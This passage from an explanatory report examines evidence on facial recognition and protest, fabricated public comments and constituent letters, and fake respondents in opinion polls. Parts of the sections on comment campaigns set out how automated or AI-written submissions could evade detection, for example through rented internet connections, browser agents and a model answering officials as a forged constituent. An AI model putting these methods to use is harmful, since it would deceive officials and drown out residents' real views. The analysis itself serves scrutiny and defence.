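The most thorough evidence on whether facial recognition reduces protest comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether unrest leads local security agencies to buy facial recognition, and whether the purchases then reduce unrest. They took 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports worldwide. They compared these with contracts awarded to facial recognition companies, which they identified among 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Police and other security agencies had signed 28,023 of the contracts with these companies. One municipal police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

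Security agencies bought more facial recognition after unrest in their prefecture, an administrative area below the province. When unrest was one standard deviation higher in one quarter, they bought about 0.20 standard deviations more in the next. That is roughly 0.7 extra contracts after 18 extra episodes of unrest, compared with an average of 1.7 contracts a quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so the agencies seem to have been reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. Police departments that had bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

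A third factor, such as rapid economic change, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To address this, the researchers predicted unrest from local weather, which the police don't control. On days when there is unrest elsewhere in China, conditions such as thunder and rainfall help predict whether a prefecture will have unrest too. An algorithm chose the best predictors from 18 weather measures and their combinations, which left the researchers less room to pick those that favored a particular result. Unrest that the weather predicted was followed by an even larger rise in purchases, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

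### Using the weather to test whether it worked

Whether the purchases reduced unrest is harder to establish. A simple comparison would make facial recognition look useless, because the places with the most unrest buy the most of it. Beraja and colleagues instead looked at how strongly different prefectures reacted to weather that tends to bring unrest. In simplified form, their model is

unrest = *a* × AI + *b* × weather + *c* × (AI × weather)

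Here "AI" is the amount of facial recognition that security agencies had bought by the end of the previous quarter, and "weather" is the amount of unrest predicted from the weather. If facial recognition suppresses unrest, *c* should be negative, because the same weather would produce less unrest where the police have more of the technology. The estimates were 0.92 for *b* and −0.23 for *c*, so one standard deviation more facial recognition cut the effect of the weather by about 25%.

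| What public bodies had bought | Effect of the weather at an average stock | Effect with one standard deviation more |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition for security agencies | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Facial recognition and cameras for security agencies | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| Facial recognition for other bodies, such as hospitals | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The last row checks whether the result could arise because rich or well-run prefectures buy more technology of every kind and also have calmer residents. If so, the weather should also affect unrest less where hospitals and schools have more facial recognition, but that effect is small enough to be chance. Cameras without facial recognition did not reduce unrest either.

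The result is suggestive but not conclusive. Purchases of facial recognition, unlike the weather, were not random, so prefectures that bought a lot of it may differ from others in ways the checks missed. The estimate of −0.23 is also only marginally statistically significant, although the evidence is somewhat stronger when the model accounts for population. Beraja and colleagues do not argue that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

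News reports are also an imperfect record of unrest. Only about a quarter of the episodes were protests. The rest were demands, such as calls for a change of policy, and threats, such as threats to boycott. The Chinese state controls the media, so unrest could seem to fall in places where officials had become better at keeping it out of the news. The researchers answer that censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest and that counts from Radio Free Asia, an American-funded broadcaster, are similar. They also found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. These checks make a large error less likely, but the last one would not detect censorship that affected all three equally.

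News also misses most small protests. Zhang and Pan found more than 100,000 protests and similar events in Chinese social media posts from 2010 to 2017, over ten times as many as the news database has for a period of about the same length. If facial recognition mainly stopped small gatherings that no newspaper would have covered, a study based on news would understate its effect.

### Cameras in 8.2 million street-view images

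*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* (2026) used software to find surveillance cameras in 8.2 million street-view images taken at 577,637 locations in China. It combined the results with data on 136,330 protests and records of which cities had bought facial recognition.

In the most heavily watched places, cameras were associated with fewer protests, but only within 200 metres. Some protests may have moved to between 200 and 400 metres away, and beyond that the cameras made no difference. Cities with facial recognition had fewer protests overall, especially where cameras were densest, but cities with many cameras did not reliably have fewer.

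The study interprets this as two effects: people avoid protesting in front of a visible camera, so the protest moves to a nearby street, while facial recognition lets the authorities find organisers and prevent the protest altogether. The evidence for the second effect is an association. Cities that bought facial recognition may also have hired more informers or spent more on settling disputes, and a count of protests cannot show that police visited anyone. The 200-metre result is also an association, but it is harder to attribute to other causes because neighbouring streets share a police force and an economy.

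The number of protests in the study matches the number in Zhang and Pan's dataset. If the study used that dataset, its protest data end in 2017, when facial recognition was less accurate than it is today. The dataset also contains many rural land disputes and relatively few ethnic or religious conflicts, so it would provide little evidence about the minorities whom China watches most closely.

Both studies find that cameras alone do little to reduce unrest across a whole city, and that facial recognition reduces it most where there are cameras to supply images of faces. Their agreement is more convincing because they use quite different records of unrest, though both rely on data about facial recognition purchases from the same decade.

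Someone also has to act on a facial recognition match. The sociologist Han Zhang argues in the Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) that information does not prevent protest by itself, so autocrats rely on local police and neighbourhood workers to use it. Autocrats used to have little idea whether these people were really patrolling. An essay from the Social Science Research Council reports that such workers in China lose one point for failing to keep records of their patrols, but two to five for failing to settle complaints and prevent collective action. Its analysis found that having more of these workers made a complaint less likely to grow into unrest, while having more cameras did not. A worker can prevent unrest by fixing the problem or by frightening the person who complained. Autocrats cannot tell which happened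 from the absence of a protest, which is one reason some of them tolerate small protests.

Most democracies have no such network of neighbourhood agents. Their police also need a legal reason to detain someone, so the Chinese results may not carry over.

### Facial recognition at protests outside China

Police elsewhere already use facial recognition on protesters. Privacy International's *The 'Authoritarian Use of Technology'* (October 2026) collects examples from democracies and autocracies. According to EDRi's *New report documents authoritarian use of technology across the globe*, some police forces in the report use facial recognition openly and others secretly, and some governments ban face coverings at protests to make identification easier. Privacy International's report also has case studies of facial recognition in Britain, Brazil, and Israel and the Occupied Palestinian Territories.

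Privacy International described several protests in its 2025 submission to the United Nations. In Moscow, police found pictures on social media of a man who had demonstrated alone in the underground. Several days later they used live facial recognition to find him there and arrest him. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his rights. Police in Vienna used facial recognition to identify and prosecute someone who had attended a climate protest in March 2023, but the case later collapsed because of police overreach at the protest.

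Russia also comes closest to the strategy of stopping organisers early. CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups, reports that Russian authorities use facial recognition to keep people who have protested before from protesting again.

Hungary has gone further than most democracies. In March 2025 its parliament rushed through three amendments within 24 hours, according to the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union's *Hungary's new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act*. The amendments targeted LGBTQ+ demonstrations such as Budapest Pride and let police use facial recognition for minor offences. CIVICUS's *Facial recognition* notes that participants risked a fine and organisers up to a year in prison. Police elsewhere usually need evidence that a protester did something illegal, but attending a banned march is itself an offence, so a photograph of someone's face there is sufficient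 evidence.

At mass youth protests in India over leaked exam papers, police deployed vans with 360-degree cameras and compared faces with police databases. Two court cases now seek to have this declared unconstitutional, according to *HRF's AI for Individual Rights Newsletter* (Human Rights Foundation). When British police planned to use live facial recognition for protests on 16 May 2026, the campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026) objected that Parliament had never explicitly authorised it and that it would deter many people from attending.

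People can defend themselves against facial recognition by covering their faces, as protesters in Hong Kong did in 2019 until the authorities banned masks. In 2025, Kazakhstan banned clothing that impedes facial recognition in public places. A British bill proposed up to a month in prison and a £1,000 fine for concealing one's identity in an area where a protest is taking place.

Campaign groups collected most of these cases to argue for limits on the technology. The cases establish that police have used it, but they cannot show how many people stayed away from protests as a result.

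### Activists and police in The Hague

Few researchers have asked both protesters and police about surveillance. Storbeck, Jacobs and colleagues did so in the Netherlands, and they summarise their research in *How do the increasing use of digital and AI-technology impact protests?* (2025). They studied the climate group Extinction Rebellion, which repeatedly blocked a motorway in The Hague in 2023. They observed three blockades and carried out 41 interviews with activists and police.

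Dutch police routinely point drones and camera cars at peaceful protesters, according to Amnesty International (2024). The police had both at these blockades and could search recorded images for faces later, but they did not use AI during the protests. Many activists nevertheless imagined that every drone and body camera used facial recognition. One wondered whether to order the book *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* under their own name.

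Some of them did withdraw, deleting posts, closing accounts and becoming reluctant to take on leading roles. But the main cause seems to have been the arrest of eight activists for sedition over their online posts, rather than the cameras. The foreign academics in the United States were also frightened mostly by a few well-publicised arrests. Young people's reluctance to lead is troubling in light of Granovetter's example, because it may matter more than marchers staying at home.

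Other activists chose to be open instead. They gave their full names, welcomed police to their training sessions, and published a newspaper advertisement in which more than 2,000 people declared their support for the blockades. The blockades also grew. Police arrested 1,579 people in May and 2,400 on a single day in September, and the protesters eventually won a concession in parliament on fossil fuel subsidies. One self-employed activist thought surveillance might even be good for his profile, which suggests that openness is much easier for people with secure positions.

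Police officers also feared cameras. Some worried that activists would identify them online, so they began to wear balaclavas, which made them look more threatening to protesters. Storbeck and colleagues recommend that police publish which tools they use, why, and on what legal basis. In The Hague this would have reassured people, because the police were doing less than activists feared. Where police do scan every face, the same openness might frighten more people away from protests, though they would be deciding on accurate information.

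The interviews cannot show how common each reaction was. The researchers found most participants through social media, and many other activists refused to take part because they worried about their privacy. Those who refused probably included some of the most frightened people.

A larger British survey has the same problem. For *Emotional responses to state repression predict collective climate action intentions*, Davies-Rommetveit, Douch and colleagues (2026) invited 160,103 people on Extinction Rebellion's UK mailing list to answer questions about protest, and analysed 1,375 replies. About a third of these respondents said police had monitored them, and 13 percent said they had been arrested. Those with more personal experience of surveillance, arrest or punishment were more willing to join disruptive protests such as roadblocks, even after accounting for their past activism. Merely expecting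 repression made some people angrier and others more afraid, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

Repression may have hardened these activists, or the boldest ones may have attracted more of it. The sample includes fewer than one in a hundred people on the list, and those who had given up protesting were less likely to reply. If cautious people leave a movement and angry ones stay, the remaining protesters will look more extreme than the public that shares their complaint, and officials can dismiss them more easily.

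### Record crowds under surveillance

The best evidence against a general chilling effect is the number of people who still protest. Organisers estimated that more than five million Americans joined the "No Kings" protests against President Trump on 14 June 2025, and nearly seven million on 18 October. Independent estimates were somewhat lower but also in the millions. A third national day of protest followed in March 2026. These protests took place while the government was expanding its surveillance and arresting foreign students over their speech. In Budapest, organisers estimated that between 100,000 and 200,000 people joined the banned Pride march in June 2025, far more than in previous years, although a new law allowed police to identify and fine them.

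These crowds show that surveillance has not silenced large numbers of angry citizens in either country, but they do not rule out that it deterred others, because turnout depends on how many people want to protest as well as on how many dare to. Suppose 5.5 million Americans wanted to march in June and 5 million did, so fear kept 9 percent at home. If 8.5 million wanted to march in October and 7 million did, turnout rose by 40 percent while the share kept at home almost doubled, to 18 percent. Observers, who can see only the turnout, could mistake its rise for a sign that fear was fading.

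Some people were deterred, including two of the professors who testified in the American case about foreign academics. Almost all noncitizens could stay away from a crowd of several million without making it look smaller.

Large crowds are also the hardest to intimidate, because no government can punish everyone in them. Suppose the authorities can punish at most 500 people after a protest, chosen at random from those they can identify. On the same kind of scale as in the nurse's case, a protester gains 20 from attending and loses 1,000 if she is punished. The table shows her expected loss from attending, based on these invented numbers.

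| Size of the protest | Police can name 1 person in 100 | Police can name everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000,000 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 500 |

Facial recognition doesn't change the protester's expected loss at the two largest protests, because the police could already identify more people than they could punish. At the smallest protest, it raises her expected loss from 10 to 500. She would otherwise attend any of the four protests, but facial recognition deters her from the two smallest.

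This would change if punishing people took as little effort as identifying them. A government that automatically posted fines to everyone its cameras recognised could punish far more than 500 people. Hungary's law made that legally possible, but after the Pride march the police said they would not fine people for attending.

Few grievances draw 100,000 protesters. A protest by the patients of one hospital or the tenants of one building might draw a few dozen people, but outsiders may have no other way of learning about a local abuse. Comparing the number of small protests before and after a police force starts using facial recognition would therefore be a better test of its effect than measuring the size of a national march.

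## Fabricated public comments and letters to officials

An official who receives 500 letters about a hospital cannot tell from the text whether 500 patients wrote them or one consultant did. Protesters prove their numbers by turning up, but letters matter most for local grievances, which rarely draw large crowds.

Astroturfing means disguising an organised campaign as spontaneous public opinion. The word plays on "grassroots" and AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass. Companies did it for years with form letters and simple bots, and officials could often recognise the letters because they were identical, but a language model can word each one differently.

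### What agencies must do with comments

Before a US federal agency makes a rule, it must usually publish a proposal, let anyone comment on it in writing, and consider the comments, a process called notice and comment. The agency must respond to every significant comment, roughly meaning any that makes a point that could change the rule. A court can strike down the rule if the agency ignored one.

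Public comments on proposed rules are legally a source of information for agencies rather than a vote. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking*, an essay from ChatGPT's early months, explains that the statutes behind most rules neither direct nor allow agencies to weigh public opinion. If a statute requires an agency to limit a pollutant to a level that protects health, one comment that exposes an error in the agency's data should matter more than 10,000 comments that merely call the limit too strict. Commenters are also not a representative sample of the public, even when all of them are real.

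This principle protects agencies fairly well against fabricated crowds, but less well against fabricated evidence. A language model can write a technical comment that cites studies nobody conducted. Brookings notes that people could always submit false information, that agency staff work hard to check what they are told, and that courts can review the result. Before language models, however, a forger needed some expertise to write a convincing technical comment.

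Because agencies have a duty to respond to comments, an opponent might also use fabricated ones just to delay a rule. Agencies use software to group comments with similar wording, so staff can answer 40,000 copies of a form letter as if they were one letter. If AI rewords the copies so much that the software can't group them, and an employee spends three minutes on each, reading them takes 2,000 hours, or about a working year. Agencies can also use language models to sort comments by meaning, which might reduce the delay.

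Regulations.gov, the website where most federal agencies collect comments, has some defences. When the essay appeared, the site used a test to tell humans from bots, and it limited each organisation that submitted comments automatically to 500 an hour. An organisation submitting at that rate day and night could still send 720,000 comments in 60 days, unless the site's managers noticed and cut it off.

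The same software can help people the process has long left out. Few parents know how to write to the Consumer Product Safety Commission about fireworks, and a chatbot can turn their experience into a clear comment. The law requires only that a person submit the comment, so drafting one with AI is legal.

### The count still makes news

The best-known case of fabricated comments began in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, when the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022) reports that almost 22 million comments arrived by the deadline and another three million afterwards. Only about 6 percent were unique. On nine occasions, more than 75,000 comments arrived in the same second. New York's attorney general concluded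 that 9.3 million comments used false identities, and that one submitter filed more than seven million of those.

The article separates three things that people tend to lump together as "fake comments":

- Mass comments are identical or nearly so, such as a charity's form letter that 5,000 members send. They can be entirely honest.
- Malattributed comments carry the name of someone who does not exist or did not send them.
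- Computer-generated comments come from software, whatever name is on them.

It concluded in 2022 that none of these amounted to a crisis, because its authors knew of no evidence of widespread harm to actual rules. But they had interviewed agency staff in 2020, before language models were in common use. One of them also co-wrote the Brookings essay, which expresses more concern because AI can produce malattributed comments that appear to contain evidence as well as opinions.

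Reporters and campaigners pay attention to the number of comments even if it carries no legal weight. In September 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Comment Deluge Shows Opposition to Nixing Endangerment Finding* (2025) reported that the Environmental Protection Agency had received more than 300,000 comments on its plan to revoke its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. The agency revoked the finding in February 2026 anyway. According to Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026), the final 436-page document relies on legal arguments and largely drops the proposal's attempt to dispute climate science. Detailed criticism may have persuaded the agency to drop the weaker scientific argument, though its lawyers could have decided that on their own.

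Until September 2026, anyone could inflate the comment counts on Regulations.gov without writing more than one comment. People who uploaded an attachment saw a question about whether it combined several people's comments, and those who answered yes could enter a number. This was presumably so that groups could submit petitions. The site accepted any number up to 999,999 and added it to the public total. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe testing this on a Bureau of Land Management proposal, where the count rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day.

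They then compared the number of comments received with the number posted for a random sample of 300 other proposals. The two numbers matched closely for all but a few.

| Proposal | Comments "received" | Comments posted | Likely reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Land Management (the test) | 1,037,743 | 4,477 | The researchers' own entry |
| Government-wide rules on federal grants | 496,606 | 164,654 | Numbers entered in the form |
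| Safety order for one Airbus model | 656,575 | 4 | Unknown, probably the form |
| Copyright Office payment rule | 91,510 | 0 | Unknown, probably the form |
| Definition of protected waters | 121,798 | 2,095 | The agency posts one copy of each form letter |

News reports had cited half a million comments on the grants proposal as a measure of public interest. Some of the difference could be real signatures on petitions, but nobody can tell from the total. The aircraft order is the strangest case, because technical documents of that type normally attract a handful of comments. Nobody had an obvious reason to falsify that count, so the cause may have been a typing error or a prank.

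The agency that runs the site removed the question on 4 September 2026. It later relabelled the count but did not correct the old totals. This loophole did not involve AI, and a small change to a web form closed it.

### Twenty thousand emails to the South Coast air district

Local bodies are more exposed to fabricated comments than federal agencies because they normally receive few comments and politicians often make the final decision. The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Most of the board members who voted in this case were also mayors, county supervisors or other local politicians.

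On 6 June 2025 the board voted seven to five against two rules on gas furnaces and water heaters. The rules would have required zero-emission models to make up 30 percent of manufacturers' sales from 2027, rising to 90 percent by 2036. Manufacturers would have paid $50 to $100 for each gas appliance within the target and $250 to $500 for each one beyond it. The district's staff had recommended the rules, which they expected to prevent about 2,500 premature deaths.

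In early 2026, the Los Angeles Times revealed that more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules had arrived through CiviClick, a Washington, D.C., company that advertises itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Items on the board's agenda usually attract only a handful of comments. Government Technology republished the investigation as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

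The people behind the campaign had already boasted about it publicly. In *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, a sponsored interview in Campaigns and Elections, the public affairs consultant Matt Klink said he had hired CiviClick to produce "real emails from real voters". CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its database. The district amended the rules halfway through, so the campaign started again and generated three times as many emails as in the first round. Klink did not tell the Los Angeles Times who had paid for the campaign. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, the utility that led much of the opposition.

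The emails worried the district's staff. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that several messages came from the same CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. One thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule his own agency had written. The district's cybersecurity team contacted 172 of the named senders to ask whether they had sent or authorised the emails. Of the five who replied, two said they had and three said they knew nothing about them.

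It is unknown whether AI wrote any of the emails, though some headlines call them AI-generated. CiviClick offers customers AI tools for personalising messages, but Clevinger denied using them in this campaign. A Sierra Club campaigner who supported the rules does not believe him. Clevinger had told the sponsored interviewer that CiviClick sent personalised messages instead of form letters. AI makes this easy, but it can also be done with a stock of interchangeable paragraphs. The district examined language patterns and technical data but reached no firm conclusion about AI, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*.

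### What five replies can prove

Three denials out of five is 60 percent, which sounds damning. But five is a very small sample. A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of true shares that are reasonably compatible with such a result. Let *p* be the share of all the senders who would deny having written. If the five who replied were a random sample, the chance of getting three or more denials would be

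10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

The lower end of the interval is the value of *p* at which three *or more* denials would have only a 2.5 percent chance, about 0.15. The upper end is the value at which three *or fewer* denials would have that same chance, about 0.95. So the true share could be anywhere from 15 to 95 percent, or roughly 3,000 to 19,000 of the 20,000 emails.

Even that range is too narrow, because the five people who replied were not a random sample. People who learn that a stranger has used their name may be especially keen to reply, which would make the share of denials too high, but invented people never reply, which would make it too low. Counting the 167 who did not reply could change the answer almost completely.

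| If the 167 silent people... | Share of the 172 who did not write |
|---|---|
| all wrote their emails | 2% |
| were like the five who replied | 60% |
| all knew nothing about them | 99% |

To estimate the share to within about 10 percentage points, the district would need roughly 100 replies. At the same response rate, it would have to contact about 3,300 people, and those who replied might still differ from those who didn't. Telephoning a smaller random sample until nearly everyone had answered would be more useful.

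The three denials still matter, since a public body should not receive even one letter in the name of someone who did not agree to it. Some of the three may have clicked on a link months earlier and forgotten. In March 2026, California lawmakers asked the state attorney general and several district attorneys to investigate, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). Investigators could learn much more than the district did, because they could demand CiviClick's records of who authorised each message.

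Even if those records showed that every sender was real and had agreed, the emails would be weak evidence of what the public wanted. If half a million people received the campaign's appeal and 20,000 messages resulted, no more than about 4 percent responded. Nobody knows what the rest thought. The senders had also all heard the same side of the argument from the same source, and sending a prepared email takes little effort. A board member who understood all this might reasonably have concluded only what she already knew, that some residents objected.

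### Did the emails change the vote?

Klink said CiviClick's work "made the ultimate difference", and sources inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. Some members who voted no also talked about public anger. Carlos Rodriguez, mayor pro tem of Yorba Linda, described constituents as "ready to run him out of town". He may have got that impression from the emails, from neighbours or from the hearing.

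Klink and Clevinger were advertising their services, so they had reason to exaggerate. Clevinger also said the campaign won by one vote, but the result was seven to five. One member changing sides would have produced a tie, and two would have had to change for the rules to win a majority.

The board was under pressure from several other directions:

- On the day of the vote, the US attorney in Los Angeles, Bill Essayli, warned the board that he would take it to court if it penalised gas appliances. A federal appeals court had already struck down a gas ban in Berkeley.
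- More than 200 people signed up to speak at a six-hour hearing, and many of them opposed the rules. The author of Legal Planet's *Why Did SoCal Air Regulators Reject Clean Air Rules?* (2025), who watched all of it and supported the rules, blamed misleading claims from the gas industry and a lack of political courage. The article does not mention the emails.
- Almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, by Klink's count.

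Local governments' opposition was also partly an organised campaign. Floodlight's *The gas lobby is weakening Southern California’s boldest clean-air plan in decades* (2025) used public records to show that employees of the gas utility had asked mayors and council members to write, testify and pass resolutions. A consultant for BizFed, a business group, drafted a letter that several local governments copied onto their own letterhead. The district's staff told Floodlight they had not known about this. The officials knew what they were signing, so the letters were not forged, but the board received one consultant's words as the separate judgement of several governments.

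Members who voted no mostly gave reasons they could have had without receiving any emails. Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* quotes Janet Nguyen, an Orange County supervisor, who said the rules would punish ordinary residents. Patricia Lock Dawson, the mayor of Riverside, said that Californians were struggling and that poverty was also a health issue. In *Supervisor V. Manuel Perez Stands with Local Policymakers in the Coachella Valley* (2025), a statement his office released three days after the vote, Perez cited the cost to households and small businesses, the electrical grid, and the lack of support from any city council in his area. These statements don't settle whether the emails affected the vote either, because politicians seldom admit that such pressure frightened them.

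The emails probably had some influence, but they probably didn't decide the vote alone. The timing supports this. By October 2024 the staff had drafted rules that would have cut nitrogen oxide emissions by 10 tons a day, and they later weakened these to 6 tons after objections about cost and technology. In June, after receiving more than 20,000 emails, the staff still recommended adoption, but the elected politicians rejected the rules. Staff who have to justify a rule with evidence can discount a flood of emails more easily than a mayor who has to face voters.

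### Smaller campaigns elsewhere

A campaign to influence local regulators may need fewer than 20,000 emails. Regulators in the San Francisco Bay Area have been considering when to enforce a similar rule, which would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that dozens of emails urged the air district to study the cost to homeowners before enforcing the rule. In spring 2026, the district's staff recommended delaying it by a year. At least 85 of the emails came from a software company working for the Bay Area Council, a business group. The oil company Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, and the council did not say what the money was for.

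The San Francisco Chronicle found ten people who said they had never sent the emails that carried their names. This is stronger evidence of false attribution than the three denials in Los Angeles, because there were more denials in a much smaller campaign. Even if everyone else had agreed to write, ten out of 85 would be 12 percent, though the Chronicle's ten may include people outside that group. As in Los Angeles, the software company advertises AI, but nobody has established that AI wrote the text.

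In North Carolina, two county commissioners received emails through CiviClick in support of a gas pipeline. Only by writing back, the commissioners learned that the constituents who had apparently sent the emails knew nothing about them.

### Ninety thousand responses about vapes

In the largest recent case, a British government department caught the fabricated responses before it made its decision. In October 2023 the Department of Health and Social Care asked the public about plans to stop anyone born in 2009 or later from ever legally buying tobacco and to discourage children from vaping, including possible restrictions on disposable vapes. The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports that the department received 118,756 responses in eight weeks and judged 90,835 of them, or 76 percent, to be fraudulent.

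The department found that the responses contained data that a person filling in the form page by page could not have produced. Many were duplicates, and they came at high speed from a small number of IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. The department excluded them, analysed the remaining 27,921, and went ahead with a ban on disposable vapes.

In October 2026, Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore published a study of the case in the journal *Tobacco Control*, based partly on a freedom of information request. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) summarises it. All but two of the flagged responses answered exactly three questions, and more than 99.9 percent of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Nearly all said that the respondent had heard about the consultation on social media.

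The flagged responses would have reversed the apparent result. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) reports that four in five valid respondents supported the restrictions. Even if all 27,921 valid respondents had answered that question, adding the flagged responses would have cut support from 80 percent to about 19 percent.

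The flagged responses to the smoking bill consultation are good evidence of automation but no evidence of AI writing, because they consisted entirely of ticked boxes, which a short script could have produced twenty years ago. Some news reports nevertheless blamed AI, including *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’* (Bowthorpe, 2026).

The department caught the responses by their technical traces, not their wording, so better writing would not have helped whoever submitted them. To escape detection, the operator would have needed thousands of different internet connections and software that moved through the form like a person. People can rent the connections, and an AI agent that uses a web browser can move through the form that way. A similar attack today could therefore be much harder to spot, particularly if each response also included a plausible paragraph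 about giving up smoking.

The researchers could not check the department's classification, and nobody has identified the sender. A vaping group could have set up a web page where supporters clicked once and software filled in the form. The responses would then have been identical, arrived from a few addresses and come from people who had heard about it on social media. If so, the department discarded some real people's opinions. The department's report describes the identification as unambiguous, and the volume makes a pure script more likely, but a clumsy campaign can produce the same technical signs as fraud.

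Hiding the source of the responses may have mattered as much as inflating their number. An international treaty requires Britain to protect its health policy from the tobacco industry, so the department asked all respondents whether they had links to that industry. It summarised the views of the 307 who disclosed links separately and gave those views no weight in its decision. The department did not ask about links to the vaping industry, and a script can be written to give any answer on the form.

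### Letters to legislators

Legislators don't have to answer the arguments in their mail and are free to consider how many voters are angry, so they are a more natural target for fabricated letters than a federal agency's comment file. In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested whether legislators' offices would treat letters written by AI differently from letters written by people. They sent about 32,000 emails to roughly 7,000 U.S. state legislators on six issues, including gun control and health care. Students wrote some of the letters, and GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, wrote the others.

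Offices answered roughly one letter in six. Their reply rate was less than two percentage points lower for letters written by GPT-3 than for those written by people, and on some issues there was no detectable difference. GPT-3's writing was crude by the standards of 2026, so the gap has probably closed.

A reply does not show that a letter persuaded anyone, because many offices send a standard answer to every constituent, and an aide may reply politely to a letter she suspects is fake. The experiment measured whether the letters got past the first reader, which fake mail must do before it can have any other effect. It did not test whether they changed legislators' estimates of public opinion. Testing that would require asking legislators, before and after the letters arrived, what they thought their voters wanted.

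Writing the letters for such a campaign now costs very little. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, a model can write 32,000 letters of 400 tokens each for about $13. Names and addresses of real constituents cost more, and a campaign that invents them risks exposure when an office checks them against its list of voters.

Officials can catch letters sent in stolen names with little effort by replying to them, as the commissioners in North Carolina did. This works only if the reply reaches the person named. A forger who controls the return address can answer as the constituent, and a language model could keep up the correspondence for as long as the office kept replying. A phone call or a letter to the constituent's home would be harder to intercept, but few offices could do that for every message.

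Officials may instead decide to trust none of their mail. Brookings warns that federal agencies may discount all comments if they can't distinguish honest ones from malicious ones. The law forbids agencies to ignore their comments entirely, but nothing similar binds legislators or most local politicians. In Planning Magazine, the California state senator Christopher Cabaldon, a former mayor, asks how he is supposed to know "what really matters to the public anymore". He has proposed a bill that would let public bodies disregard comments from AI systems.

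If the board stopped reading its email, residents would lose more than the gas utility or BizFed would. Those organizations had staff who could telephone a mayor, and the board would still consider a mayor's letter. A resident who supported or opposed the rules could only write to the board, or take a day off work and wait her turn among 200 speakers.

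## Opinion polls answered by machines

A resident who has no time to write to the board or attend its hearings may still get to tell a pollster what she thinks. Because the pollster decides whom to ask, a campaign can't inflate the result by getting more supporters to write in. If the South Coast air board had surveyed 1,000 randomly chosen residents, it would probably have learned more about public opinion than it did from 20,000 emails. Courtney Kennedy, then Pew Research Center's vice president of methods, explains in the centre's *Q&A* on AI and polling (2026) that polls show leaders what hardships people face and what they want the government to do differently.

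All of this assumes that people answer the questions. AI agents can now pose as survey participants, and some companies have begun to publish "polls" in which software simulates the public.

### How pollsters find people

Pew draws a probability sample, which means it chooses people at random from nearly the whole population. It mails invitations to addresses selected from a list of US homes, and nobody can volunteer. An opt-in panel accepts anyone who signs up, often through an online advertisement that offers a reward for each survey. Opt-in polls cost less and can give similar results on broad questions such as approval of the president, but they are less accurate for young adults and for rare behaviour or beliefs.

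Random selection doesn't solve everything, because most people refuse to take part. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that recent American election polls commonly have response rates below 2 percent. In one poll from May 2024, 54.4 percent of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4 percent of the people contacted had responded. Without assumptions about the people who didn't respond, his true support could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 99.4 percent.

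Pollsters narrow that range by weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population in age, education and other traits. This works only if people who answer think like people with the same traits who don't answer.

Opt-in panels had a problem with fake answers before AI agents arrived. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) analysed a survey of 11,114 people taken just after the 2024 presidential election. The survey included trap questions whose true answer was almost certainly no. One in ten respondents said they had visited the International Space Station, and 18 percent answered yes to at least one trap question. Only about 1 percent gave a written answer that looked AI-generated, although subtler ones may have escaped notice.

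Removing the fake respondents made the estimate of the election result worse. The unscreened poll showed a tie at 48 percent, close to the true result of about 50 to 48 for Trump. Screening with trap questions put Kamala Harris 3 points ahead, and a commercial screening service put her 6 points ahead. According to Mercer, the genuine respondents included too many Harris supporters, while the fake ones tended to say they had voted for the winner, so the two errors had cancelled out in the unscreened poll.

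Such errors can also reach the news. The Independent's *Poll claiming increase in UK church attendance scrapped due to major flaw* (2026) describes a YouGov survey that appeared to show a revival of churchgoing, notably among the young. In *Conclusions of investigation into 2024 Bible Society study*, YouGov blames fraudulent respondents, who had shifted the key result by a few points, but does not say that they used AI.

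### A respondent that remembers who it is

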